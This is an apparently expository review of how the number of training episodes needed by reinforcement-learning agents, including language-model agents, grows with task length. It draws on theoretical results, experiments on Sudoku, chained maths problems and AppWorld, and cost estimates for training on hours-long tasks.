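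Long tasks make such groups common. As in Emadi's example, an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, and needs every step to be right, completes 37% of 100-step tasks but 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks (0.99^1000). About one group in 1,500 contains no success at 100 steps, while at 1,000 steps all but about one in 1,400 contain none. At 1,000 steps, the agent plays about 23,000 episodes, or 23 million steps, for each success.

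The table gives the share of groups of 16 that contain at least one success and one failure, and so produce a gradient.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 80% | 99.9% | 0.07% |
| 99.9% | 15% | 80% | 99.9% |

An agent learns most readily from tasks about as long as the average number of steps between its mistakes. Larger groups of attempts let it learn from longer tasks, but this length grows slowly with group size. If the agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an even chance of containing a success on a 314-step task. A group of 1,024 has the same chance at 726 steps. Halving the failure rate per step raises the length for a group of 16 from 314 to 631 steps.

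### Are errors independent and permanent?

This arithmetic assumes that the agent is equally reliable at every step, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the episode. Real agents violate these assumptions, sometimes doing better than the arithmetic predicts and sometimes worse.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, found that accuracy can fall faster with chain length than it would if errors were independent. They chained school mathematics problems together so that each answer became an input to the next problem, and tested a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model solved 82.79% of single problems. With independent errors, it would have solved 68.54% of chains of two and 56.75% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.06% and 20.07%. They suggest that chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, and add a second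 reliability factor to each step to represent these skills.

Agents that can recover from mistakes complete more long tasks. A coding agent that runs tests can notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its rate of permanent errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes 37% of 1,000-step tasks instead of 0.004%.

Differences in difficulty between tasks also help. Suppose the agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 98% reliable on the rest. Its average per-step reliability is slightly below 99%, but it completes about 18% of all 1,000-step tasks, nearly all from the easier half. The groups from the easier tasks produce gradients even though the others almost never do.

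### How often does the starting model succeed?

Coverage measures how rarely a pretrained model produces a successful episode, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues define it as one divided by the probability of an optimal response, averaged over tasks. For a single task, this is the average number of attempts needed for the first success, so the agent with 99% reliability per step has a coverage of 2.7 at 100 steps and 23,000 at 1,000 steps. Hard tasks dominate the average. If 99 tasks take two attempts each and one takes a million, the coverage is about 10,000.

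Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi separate the number of responses the model generates from the number that a grader scores, which ordinary policy-gradient training combines. They use a related measure of coverage, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model. The best policy here is one that earns a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. They prove that the number of generated responses must grow with this ratio, up to a limit set by how strongly the training penalises drift, unless the algorithm scores a sizeable fraction of all possible responses.

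The number of scored responses doesn't have to grow with coverage. The SpannerSampling algorithm generates many responses but scores only prompt-response pairs whose features differ enough from those already scored. The number of features, d, limits how many such pairs there can be. This would save a lot of time if a model wrote proofs and a slow program checked them. It would save less for an agent that uses tools, because generating each attempt requires running the whole episode.

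Coverage is much better at single steps than over whole responses. At each step, the best policy is only 1/0.99, or 1.01, times as likely as the 99% agent to take the right action, but these ratios multiply to 23,000 over 1,000 steps. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi show that an algorithm needs only coverage at each step if it can return to partial responses and explore from there. The number of samples is then polynomial in the horizon. The result requires the best policy's choice at every step to depend linearly on the features, and they call it a proof of concept.

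*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* shows how sample complexity depends on the starting model, for a simplified language model in which only the last layer is trained. Each task has one correct response, and γ measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. If the starting model produces the correct response with probability α, about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² scores are enough to reduce the error to ε. For the 1,000-step task, 1/α is 23,000. If the starting model is no better than random guessing among k tokens at each of N positions, 1/α is k^N, as for the blind combination lock. With a score after every token, the worst case falls to about Nk, as for the lock with visible positions.

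The paper also compares the language model Qwen3-8B before and after post-training on the MATH-500 problems. Post-training raised the probability of a correct answer on much of the set, but on the hardest problems the estimated probability was zero both before and after. A finite number of samples can't distinguish an impossible answer from a very rare one, so the result is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it.

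### Coverage can get worse during training

A policy-gradient method samples from a model that changes during training, so good initial coverage isn't enough. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can destroy that coverage, even with exact gradients and no noise.

Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 0.1, a decent answer, worth 0.9, with probability 0.8, and a useless answer, worth 0, otherwise. Its average score is 0.82. For a simple policy with one adjustable weight per answer, the gradient for each weight is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. This is 0.018 for the best answer and 0.064 for the decent one. The update therefore raises the decent answer's weight so much more that the best answer becomes less likely, although the average score rises.

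In Huang and colleagues' construction, the starting model needs at most about six attempts on average to find an optimal answer. During training, this number rises to a value exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the target final error, and the number of updates needed is also exponential in 1/√ε. Cutting ε to a quarter doubles the exponent. Many trainers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement also lets coverage collapse.

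Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly replace the reference model with the latest version of the policy. Each round then makes only a small, safe improvement, and the improvements accumulate. If the reward is linear in the features, a version of PPO with these resets needs a number of samples proportional to the starting model's coverage, to the number of features and to 1/ε³. The analysis treats the whole response as one action, so the horizon doesn't appear explicitly, but it still affects the number of samples through coverage, which grows exponentially with the length of the task if reliability per step stays fixed.

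### Learning long tasks from demonstrations

Whether reliability per step stays fixed depends on how the starting model learned. Pretraining on text and fine-tuning on demonstrations are forms of *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to predict what an expert does next. Theorists long thought that this approach scales badly with the horizon. If the imitator errs on a fraction e of steps, it makes eH errors on average in an episode of H steps, and each could lose the whole reward. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the loss could reach eH².

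Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the number of expert episodes needed for imitation can be independent of H. Suppose, for example, that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and its rule is on a list of a million candidates. We record n of its episodes and pick any rule that matches every recorded action. A rule that departs from the expert in at least 10% of episodes matches all n recordings with probability at most 0.9^n. With 160 episodes, the chance that any such rule on the list matches them all is below 5%. So if the total reward per episode is at most 1, then with probability above 95% the chosen rule loses at most 0.1 on average compared with the expert, however long the episodes are.

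Errors don't compound in this argument because it counts episodes with at least one departure instead of wrong steps. Until the first departure, the imitator visits exactly the states that the expert would have visited. The probability of a departure is therefore the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control, so it can be estimated from the recorded data.

The general theorem covers the logarithmic loss, which sums −log π(a|s) over all the expert's actions and is also the standard loss for training language models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in value compared with a deterministic expert is at most

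8R log(2N/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward and N is the number of candidate policies. The expert's policy must be among them. The logarithm of N must also not grow with H, which requires the same parameters to be in use at every step. If each step has its own parameters, the logarithm grows in proportion to H. The table shows how the number of demonstrations grows for a fixed error in value.

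| Largest total reward | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doesn't depend on H | H |
| H | H | H² |

If the expert's policy is stochastic, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, but it still doesn't depend on H when the total reward is at most 1 and the policy shares parameters across time steps.

Foster, Block and Misra tested demonstrations of different lengths on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. After they rescaled the rewards to a common range, the walker's loss depended on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. In BeamRider, longer demonstrations helped slightly. Results for a language model that generates text were also largely independent of length, though less clear-cut.

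An imitator that departs from the expert in 10% of 1,000-step episodes is right at about 99.99% of steps. If it had learned from 100-step demonstrations and departed from the expert in 10% of 100-step episodes, it would be right at only about 99.9% of steps. Accuracy per step can therefore rise with the length of the demonstrations, whereas the earlier arithmetic is based on a fixed 99%. But the guarantee only covers episodes as long as the demonstrations. If its accuracy per step stayed the same, the imitator trained on 100-step demonstrations would complete about 35% of 1,000-step episodes without a mistake.

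Demonstrations are effective because they show the right action at every step. One demonstration is enough to learn to open the combination lock that takes 10^12 blind attempts. But someone must already be able to do the task, and the theorem compares the imitator with the expert, not with the best policy.

### Does pretraining cover long sequences?

Reinforcement learning can start from a model that imitates its training data much less faithfully, as long as the model sometimes succeeds. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study when next-token prediction produces such a model. They define the *coverage profile* as the share of sequences in the training distribution whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability under that distribution. They prove that this share determines how well the model does when it gets about N attempts and keeps the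 best.

The usual measure of a language model's quality, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, suggests worse scaling. The divergence adds up over the tokens, so it can grow in proportion to the sequence length. Converting it directly into a number of attempts then gives a number that grows exponentially with length.

The conversion is too pessimistic because a few badly modelled sequences can dominate the divergence. Suppose a word occurs in one document in 1,000 but in none of the 500 training documents. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives the word probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite. But if the model is otherwise accurate, it still covers 99.9% of documents.

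Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that the coverage profile of a model trained by next-token prediction doesn't have to get worse as sequences get longer. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew linearly with length, while the coverage profile was the same for three different lengths. The theorem assumes that training finds the model that fits the data best. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a linear model, their guarantee depends on length, but normalising the gradients removes this dependence.

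All of this concerns coverage of the training data. If the data contain few successful episodes of a long task, a model can cover the data well and still almost never complete the task.

### The effective horizon

Coverage counts complete successes, but an agent can also learn from scores that only roughly indicate how to improve. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure of difficulty that accounts for such scores, based on GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), a simple algorithm for deterministic tasks.

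At the first step, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it plays randomly to the end of the episode, and it repeats this m times to get an average score. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and does the same at the next step. With A actions, this takes H²A^k m time steps in total, or HA^k m episodes. The *effective horizon* is the smallest possible value of

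k + log_A m,

where m is large enough for GORP to find an optimal policy at least half the time. The total cost is then H² times A to the power of the effective horizon, while in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of steps on the order of HA^H.

When only one sequence of actions earns any reward, as in the combination lock, the effective horizon is about as long as the actual one. If every correct action earns a point until the first mistake, the effective horizon is close to 1, apart from logarithmic terms, because random play scores noticeably better after a correct action than after a wrong one. The effective horizon stays the same if the agent receives all its points at the end. An outcome reward therefore doesn't by itself make a deterministic task hard if the score gives credit for partial success.

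GORP can also use a pretrained policy instead of random play. Suppose a task has ten actions and only one sequence of 1,000 actions succeeds. With random play, the effective horizon is about 1,000. With a policy that is right 99% of the time, GORP needs about 80,000 continuations per action, and the effective horizon falls to about 6. GORP would still need about 800 million episodes because it repeats its search at every step. Sampling the pretrained policy until it succeeds once would take only about 23,000 attempts, and that success gives the full sequence of actions.

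To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid puzzles. The tasks have horizons of 10 to 200 steps, and the researchers listed every state and transition so they could calculate the theoretical bounds exactly. They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN (a version of Q-learning with a neural network), for 5 million time steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

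In 104 of the 155 tasks, the action with the best average score under random play was always optimal. This was true of 84% of the tasks that PPO solved and 40% of those it didn't.

The next table shows how well four bounds predicted the results. For the tasks that PPO solved, the first two columns of numbers give the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps, and the factor by which a typical prediction was off. The last two columns show how often each bound correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed. The planning-window bound includes only rewards within a fixed number of steps.

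| Bound | Correlation, PPO | Typical factor, PPO | Success predicted, PPO | Success predicted, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7 × 10^10 | 63% | 76% |
| Exploration bonuses (SA episodes) | 0.26 | 20 | 67% | 77% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% | 86% |

The SA bound applies to algorithms that explore systematically, and the number of episodes it gives doesn't depend on the horizon. It is a poor predictor of which tasks are hard for PPO. The effective horizon predicts this much better, about as well as DQN's results do. It has a clear advantage in predicting whether PPO succeeds, where always guessing "success" would be right for 61% of tasks. For DQN, that guess is right for 75% of tasks, and the planning window predicts success almost as well as the effective horizon.

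The effective horizon is less convincing as a measure for pretrained policies. Laidlaw and colleagues gave PPO a pretrained starting policy in 82 tasks and compared the predicted change in the number of steps with the actual change. The correlation was 0.57, so the effective horizon gave some indication of where pretraining would help most. But its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.7, which is worse than the factor of 2.2 from predicting no change.

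Nobody could calculate the effective horizon of a realistic software task, because the calculation requires a complete list of states and transitions. The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to apply what the agent learned in one situation to a similar one. Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic tasks partly to avoid having to consider generalisation, since an agent can solve such tasks by memorising a sequence of actions. A language-model agent can't solve its tasks this way if it faces a different one in every episode.

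## What do experiments with language-model agents show as tasks get longer?

Longer tasks usually change several things at once for a language-model agent. The agent succeeds less often, has to read a longer record of its own work, and may need skills in the later steps that it did not need in the earlier ones. Training can also become unstable and make the agent worse instead of just slowing its learning. Few experiments separate these factors. Most also report how well an agent performs after a fixed amount of training, not how many episodes it needs to reach a given level.

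### The same puzzle with more empty cells

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tried to isolate the effect of length by building tasks in which the number of actions grows but the decision rules and reasoning stay the same. In one task, the agent fills in a 9-by-9 Sudoku grid, and the number of empty cells sets the horizon. A puzzle with 30 empty cells takes three times as many entries as one with 10, but if both need the same kind of deduction, no single entry should be much harder. The other tasks were Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). According to labindex's *horizon length*, a note on the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated their tests on a model with 4 billion.

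In a study by Kim and colleagues, greater length alone made training unstable. WisPaper's summary of the study, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), describes four levels of puzzle length. Training worked on the two shorter levels, but performance collapsed on the two longer ones, which had 20 to 30 empty cells. Kim and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment.

Rare success can explain why an agent stops learning, but not why it gets worse. Methods like GRPO learn nothing from groups in which every attempt fails, so the damage must come from groups with mixed results. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the update makes everything in the other 15 less likely, including their correct entries. These errors cancel out over many groups, but a single batch may contain too few successes for that. The collapse is therefore partly a failure of the training method. Lower bounds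 on sample complexity don't explain why extra episodes would make an agent worse.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the number of decisions, since extra turns normally also add text for the model to read.

### Fewer turns or nearer rewards

Kim and colleagues stabilised training with macro actions and subgoals, which also improved performance on the longer tasks. A *macro action* lets the agent do several things in one turn, such as filling in three cells. A *subgoal* is an intermediate target with its own reward, such as completing one 3-by-3 block. WisPaper reports that macro actions worked better when the model chose how many cells to fill than when the number was fixed.

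Suppose an agent fills in each cell correctly with probability 0.98. It then completes 30 cells without a mistake about 55% of the time, whether it fills one cell per turn or uses macro actions to fill three, as long as accuracy per cell stays the same. Macro actions do shorten the context and reduce how often the agent must decide what to do next, though the agent no longer sees the updated grid after every entry. The benefit of macro actions suggests that the number of turns matters separately from the number of correct entries, but it could also come from the shorter context.

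Subgoals make rewards more common. If an agent gets each cell right with probability 0.9 and a puzzle has 27 empty cells, it solves the whole puzzle 6% of the time. If the empty cells are spread evenly, each block has three, and the agent completes a given block 73% of the time. Rewarding each completed block is a form of segment feedback, which needs someone who can check the blocks.

In a further test described by labindex, the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again during training, and the model eventually collapsed, which strengthens the case that length was responsible. But the study's main results are about stability and success rates, not how the number of episodes needed for a given success rate grows with H.

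In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found a similar bottleneck outside language models, in agents that learn from recorded data how to reach any goal a user specifies. Standard algorithms failed on complex long tasks even with a billion recorded transitions and larger neural networks. Like the tabular algorithms, these pass value estimates back from step to step, so errors can build up.

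Their method, SHARSA, shortens this chain by adding up the recorded rewards over n steps before relying on a value estimate. With n = 50, a 1,000-step episode has 20 links instead of 1,000. SHARSA also divides the policy into a part that picks nearby subgoals and a part that chooses actions to reach them. The standard algorithms failed even with a billion transitions, which suggests that accumulated error limited them rather than a shortage of data. GRPO doesn't pass value estimates backwards, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

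### When does dividing a task reduce the number of samples?

*HiMAC* (2026) uses subgoals with language-model agents. A planner writes a list of subgoals in plain language, and an executor carries them out one at a time. HiMAC trains the two in alternation, keeping the executor fixed while the planner learns which plans the executor can carry out. If both learned at once, the executor's abilities would keep changing while the planner learned to choose subgoals for it.

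In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) analyse how such a division affects sample complexity. They split a response into K segments, give each segment its own policy, and assume that the total reward is the average of the K segment rewards. If each segment's reward depends only on that segment, the hardest subtask determines the sample complexity. If rewards also depend on earlier segments, the difficulties of the subtasks add up. For example, if four subtasks need 1,000 episodes each and a fifth needs 5,000, training requires about 5,000 episodes in the first case and could require 9,000 in the second.

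Much long work falls into the second case. In a software project, one component's code is of little use if it relies on an interface that another component lacks. Engineers can still train the components as if they were independent, but the agents then optimise a somewhat different reward from the one that matters. Su and Wu find that dividing the task helps only when this mismatch is small enough compared with the number of samples saved. Their theory also doesn't cover all-or-nothing tasks, because an average gives credit for every good segment.

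### Chains of school mathematics problems

Motwani and colleagues also used their chains of school mathematics problems for training. In one chain, the first problem is to find how much a babysitter earned, the second uses that answer to set the price of a wallet, and the third uses the second answer as the number of pages in a letter. The model writes a single response, and the reward depends only on the last answer. The horizon is the number of problems in the chain, since the model gets no replies from an environment.

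They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct on a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks that gets harder. The curriculum started with 200 updates on single problems, then moved on to chains of two problems, and so on up to five, with 200 training examples at each length. They compared this with three other ways of using the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of test chains that each model solved.

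| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Dividing each figure by the one to its left gives a rough estimate of how often a model solves the last problem in a chain after solving the earlier ones. The curriculum raised this rate from 42% to 68% for the second problem and from 33% to 52% for the fourth, but it stayed at about 52% for the fifth. Most of the gain on chains of five therefore came from solving the earlier problems more often. These estimates are imprecise because the models solve few long chains and each chain length has its own test set.

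Motwani and colleagues attribute the poor result from training on chains of five problems to a lack of successes to learn from. The original model solved 3.6% of these chains. If all the chains were equally hard, 44% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, so the signal was sparse but not absent. In the mixed training, a fifth of the chains had two problems, and the model's success rate on these fell from 35% to 12.7%. Rare success can't explain that decline. As with Sudoku, some of the trouble probably came from the training method, and the curriculum may have helped partly by avoiding that trouble.

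The model trained on the curriculum also solved 2% to 4% of chains with six to eight problems, compared with less than 1% for the original model. It kept this advantage when each model got 128 attempts, whereas a model trained on single problems had little advantage left. This suggests that the curriculum enabled the model to solve chains that the original model couldn't, rather than only making it find the same solutions more often. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the curriculum raised accuracy from 5.1% to 10.5%, while training on single problems raised it to 6.9%. Scores also rose on most of the other tests, but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on a set of geometry problems.

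These figures all measure final performance. Motwani and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring sample complexity, because it tested how many long examples the model needs. They compared curricula with the same total number of examples but different shares of short and long chains, and trained the model at each stage until accuracy stopped improving. Curricula with somewhat fewer long chains reached the same accuracy but required more computation. This tradeoff is useful because long tasks with reliable answers are often expensive to obtain.

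### Why starting short can save exponentially many samples

Motwani and colleagues support the curriculum with a theorem about a simplified model of long tasks. Let q_j be the probability that the agent gets step j right after getting all the earlier steps right. It completes the first h steps with probability

s_h = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_h.

The agent learns by REINFORCE, with its average reward as the baseline, and gets a reward of 1 only if every step is right. If it estimates the gradient from N episodes, the *signal-to-noise ratio* of the estimate is proportional to N · s_h. This ratio is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. To make reliable progress, the agent needs enough episodes to keep the ratio above a fixed level.

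If every q_j starts at 0.5, the agent completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so training on the full task needs batches of about a million episodes, ignoring constants. A 40-step task needs batches of about 10^12. Larger batches only remove noise from the update. Even with a perfect update, the guaranteed improvement shrinks in proportion to s_h², which is a reduction by a factor of about 10^12 for the 20-step task.

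The curriculum trains on one step until q₁ reaches 1 − ε, then on two steps until q₂ does, and so on. For the agent to eventually complete all H steps half the time, ε can be about 0.7/H. When training on step k begins, the agent already completes the previous steps at least half the time, so most attempts provide information about the new step. Near the end of a stage, the agent makes a mistake on the new step in only about one of every 1/ε attempts, and the batch has to be large enough to contain some of these mistakes. That takes about 29 episodes for 20 steps and 58 for 40, again ignoring constants. The total number of episodes is therefore polynomial in H.

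The proof assumes that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps and that its progress on a step doesn't slow too abruptly near the end of a stage. It also assumes that each step requires its own skill, which training on shorter tasks can't improve. The experiment partly supports this last assumption. The estimated success rate on the third problem was 57% for the original model and 51% after training on chains of two, but 67% after training on chains of three.

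The grader must also be able to score the task at every length. For the combination lock, this would mean training first on a lock that needs only the first button, then on one that needs the first two. At each stage, the agent learns whether its latest button is right, much as it does on the lock with visible positions. The theorem is consistent with the exponential lower bounds for tasks with a single final score because the shorter tasks provide extra scores. Motwani and colleagues also prove that rewards at every step lead to the same polynomial scaling.

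The theorem compares two ways of using REINFORCE and doesn't rule out a better algorithm for full-length tasks. The advantage also depends on the starting model being weak, since an agent that already completes a good share of the full-length tasks can train on them directly.

### Do skills from short tasks carry over to longer ones?

Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with reduced horizons also did better on longer versions of their tasks, without further training. They call this *horizon generalisation*. According to WisPaper, a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45, but it did not learn to handle puzzles that require an unfamiliar technique.

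*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports much weaker transfer to longer tasks. The study trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on examples of correct actions, without rewards, using workflows of 4, 8 or 16 steps. After training on four-step workflows, the model completed all workflows of that length, but only 25% of the eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones. Given a correct history of the earlier steps, it chose the right action beyond the fourth step 69% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50% of the time in 16-step workflows.

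These accuracies are enough to explain the failures. At 69% accuracy per step, four additional steps all succeed about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%, and at 50%, 12 additional steps almost never all succeed. The model thus became less reliable at positions it hadn't seen in training, and its errors compounded over the additional steps.

The two studies may differ because a Sudoku grid shows everything the agent needs to know, and the same rules apply to every entry. In the workflows, the agent accumulates material, so late steps look different from early ones. The theory makes a similar distinction between time-homogeneous and time-inhomogeneous problems. The workflow study notes that it can't separate the effects of the number of steps from those of the number and size of the accumulated items.

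The study also warns against using its results to compare sample efficiency. A training set of 800 example actions contains 200 workflows of four steps but only 50 of 16 steps. The two runs therefore use the same number of example steps, but one has four times as many episodes.

For some tasks, models must start with easier versions. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to solve Sudoku puzzles presented as images. Supervised training followed by GRPO improved its results on easy and medium puzzles, but it still did poorly on hard ones. Methods that concentrate on a model's errors made this problem worse, because they selected puzzles on which every attempt failed. A curriculum that adapted to the model's progress did better. The harder puzzles had larger grids and also needed more steps of deduction, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length, as Kim and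 colleagues tried to do. *KLong* (2026) uses a related approach, first training an agent on pieces of long recorded episodes and then using reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits.

### Forty interactions and 72 tasks

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, did not need a curriculum. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for purposes such as email, payments and shopping. In one task, the agent must pay two friends the amounts they requested by text message. The agent writes Python code, reads the result and continues for up to 40 interactions, which can take 32,000 tokens.

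The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 72 tasks from 24 scenarios, with six attempts per task, so one pass through the training set takes 432 episodes. The reward is the fraction of unit tests that the agent passes, so a nearly correct attempt earns partial credit, although the researchers describe it as a simple reward for completing the task. Success rose from 39.2% to 71.3% on the standard test set and from 21.0% to 45.7% on a harder set with unfamiliar apps. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 61.9% and 36.7% on the same two sets.

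The agent learned from only 72 different tasks, but it attempted each one many times, so this doesn't show that it needs few episodes. It also had a favourable starting success rate of 39%. If all tasks were equally hard, about 94% of groups of six attempts would contain both a success and a failure. Unit-test scores can also differ between two failed attempts. The study trained with a single limit of 40 interactions, so it doesn't show how sample complexity grows with the horizon.

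The agent mainly learned habits that apply throughout an episode. It consulted the documentation about 60% more often and gave up after failed calls about a third as often. It could therefore pool experience from many steps, as the horizon-free algorithms do. The researchers themselves emphasise the variety of the agent's attempts, which they argue helped it explore and kept it from memorising the 72 tasks. When the trained agent tried one task 100 times, it succeeded 98 times, and 94 of the successes used a unique sequence of calls.

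### How much of the difficulty comes from the optimiser?

The same study shows that success on long episodes can depend on how PPO limits its updates. PPO saves computation by learning several times from the same batch of episodes. The model changes with each update, so PPO compares the new probability of its actions with the old one and ignores data when the ratio moves too far from 1. The researchers applied this rule to whole episodes, to turns and to single tokens, with the following success rates.

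| Unit for the ratio | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 53.3% | 27.7% |
| Turn | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Token | 71.3% | 45.7% |

The ratio for an episode is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token becomes 0.01% more likely, an episode of 3,000 tokens becomes 35% more likely, and PPO may discard all of it. The problem gets worse with every added token, even if the task requires no more decisions. Training was unstable when the rule for discarding data was applied to turns or whole episodes. All three runs used the same tasks, rewards and starting model, so the 18-point gap on the standard test comes from the optimiser. Dividing the advantages by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, also reduced the score on that test from 71.3% to 61.9%. The published error ranges cover repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training, so smaller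 differences between methods may not be reliable.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes two other ways in which long episodes can destabilise training. After many turns, two attempts at the same task may be in very different situations, so GRPO's group average is a poor baseline for either of them. Replies from tools can also lead the model to produce very unlikely tokens, which can cause extremely large updates. The paper also claims that the variance of the final result can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can't be literally true for a pass/fail score, whose variance is at most 1/4, but the noise can grow exponentially relative to the effect of a single action.

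*Long-MDR* (2026) found that, when training research agents, the model sometimes stopped varying its actions while still far from its best performance. Small changes in variety at each step have a large effect over a long episode. If the average uncertainty of an action falls from 0.5 to 0.4 bits, the number of typical 100-action episodes falls from about 2^50 to 2^40, a factor of about 1,000. Once variety has fallen for some time and the reward has stopped rising, the remedy is to return to an earlier version of the model and resume training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for variety.

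### Longer context and longer limits

An agent can also fail on a long task because it reaches its context limit, the maximum amount of text the model can process. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes search agents that reach this limit before they give an answer, so the episode ends without useful feedback even if the search was going well. A higher limit solves this problem but fills the context with old search results, which can distract the model. LexiHorizon therefore keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the most recent tool outputs. This makes success more common without changing the task or the number of decisions it requires, so a comparison between short and long searches under a fixed context limit would partly measure the effect of the limit.

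Raising the limit on an agent's steps can help or harm training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO. A limit of 50 steps helped on AppWorld, where complex tasks involve several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. Adjusting the limit during training gave the best results on both benchmarks and used 25% fewer tokens per update than GRPO in the middle of training. These results concern the step limit, which can be much higher than the number of steps an agent needs.

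*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found a related drawback in agents that work at the command line. Agents trained with the longest horizon were better at recovering from errors, but they sometimes kept correcting a script that already worked and broke it. On one simple task, the agent trained with the longest horizon succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23 rounds on average, compared with five of eight and 13 rounds for an agent trained with half that horizon. Eight attempts are too few to establish that the success rates differ, but successful runs also became longer across the whole set of tasks.

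### What would a measurement of sample complexity look like?

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how agents' performance declines as the horizon grows. It also points out that researchers often can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from the software around it, which manages its memory and handles errors.

A direct test could use Sudoku puzzles with 10, 20 and 40 empty cells, and count the episodes an agent needs to solve 80% of the puzzles at each length. Showing the agent only the current grid would keep the context short, but longer puzzles would still require more accuracy per cell. Solving 80% of puzzles requires an error rate of 2.2% per cell with 10 empty cells and 0.56% with 40. To separate the effect of length from that of rare success, the researchers could choose starting models that solve the same share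 of puzzles at each length, for example 20%. If the number of episodes still grew with length, rare success at the start could not be the reason.

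## What would it take to train on tasks that last hours or days?

If an agent needs 10,000 eight-hour episodes to learn a task, a single agent would take 80,000 hours, or about nine years. A thousand agents running in parallel could play that many episodes in 80 hours, but they would all be using the same policy. To improve, the agent has to play a batch of episodes, update its policy, and play the next batch with the new one.

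The table assumes 10,000 episodes, 200 updates in a row and a price of $5 per agent-hour. The price is only an illustration, because the real one depends on the model and the tools it uses. Each update uses 50 episodes and has to wait until they finish. With 8-hour episodes, training therefore takes at least 200 × 8 = 1,600 hours, or 67 days, however many machines run in parallel. With 30-second episodes, the same 200 updates take 1 hour and 40 minutes.

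| Length of an episode | Agent-hours | Shortest training time | Cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 83 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $420 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 8 days | $50,000 |
| 8 hours | 80,000 | 67 days | $400,000 |
| 1 week | 1.68 million | 3.8 years | $8.4 million |

A large AI company could easily afford the $400,000, but the 67 days are harder to avoid. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents per day in October 2026, at list prices. At that rate, 167 researchers use $400,000 worth in a day.

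Money becomes a bigger constraint when a task needs more episodes. In the earlier example with 100 equal choices and a pass/fail label, the agent needed 430,000 episodes. If each episode lasted eight hours, training would cost about $17 million. With 1,000 choices, the agent needed 61 million episodes, which would cost $2.4 billion.

The eight hours here are the agent's running time, not the human working time that METR uses to describe tasks. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person eight hours takes the agent two, so 200 updates take 17 days.

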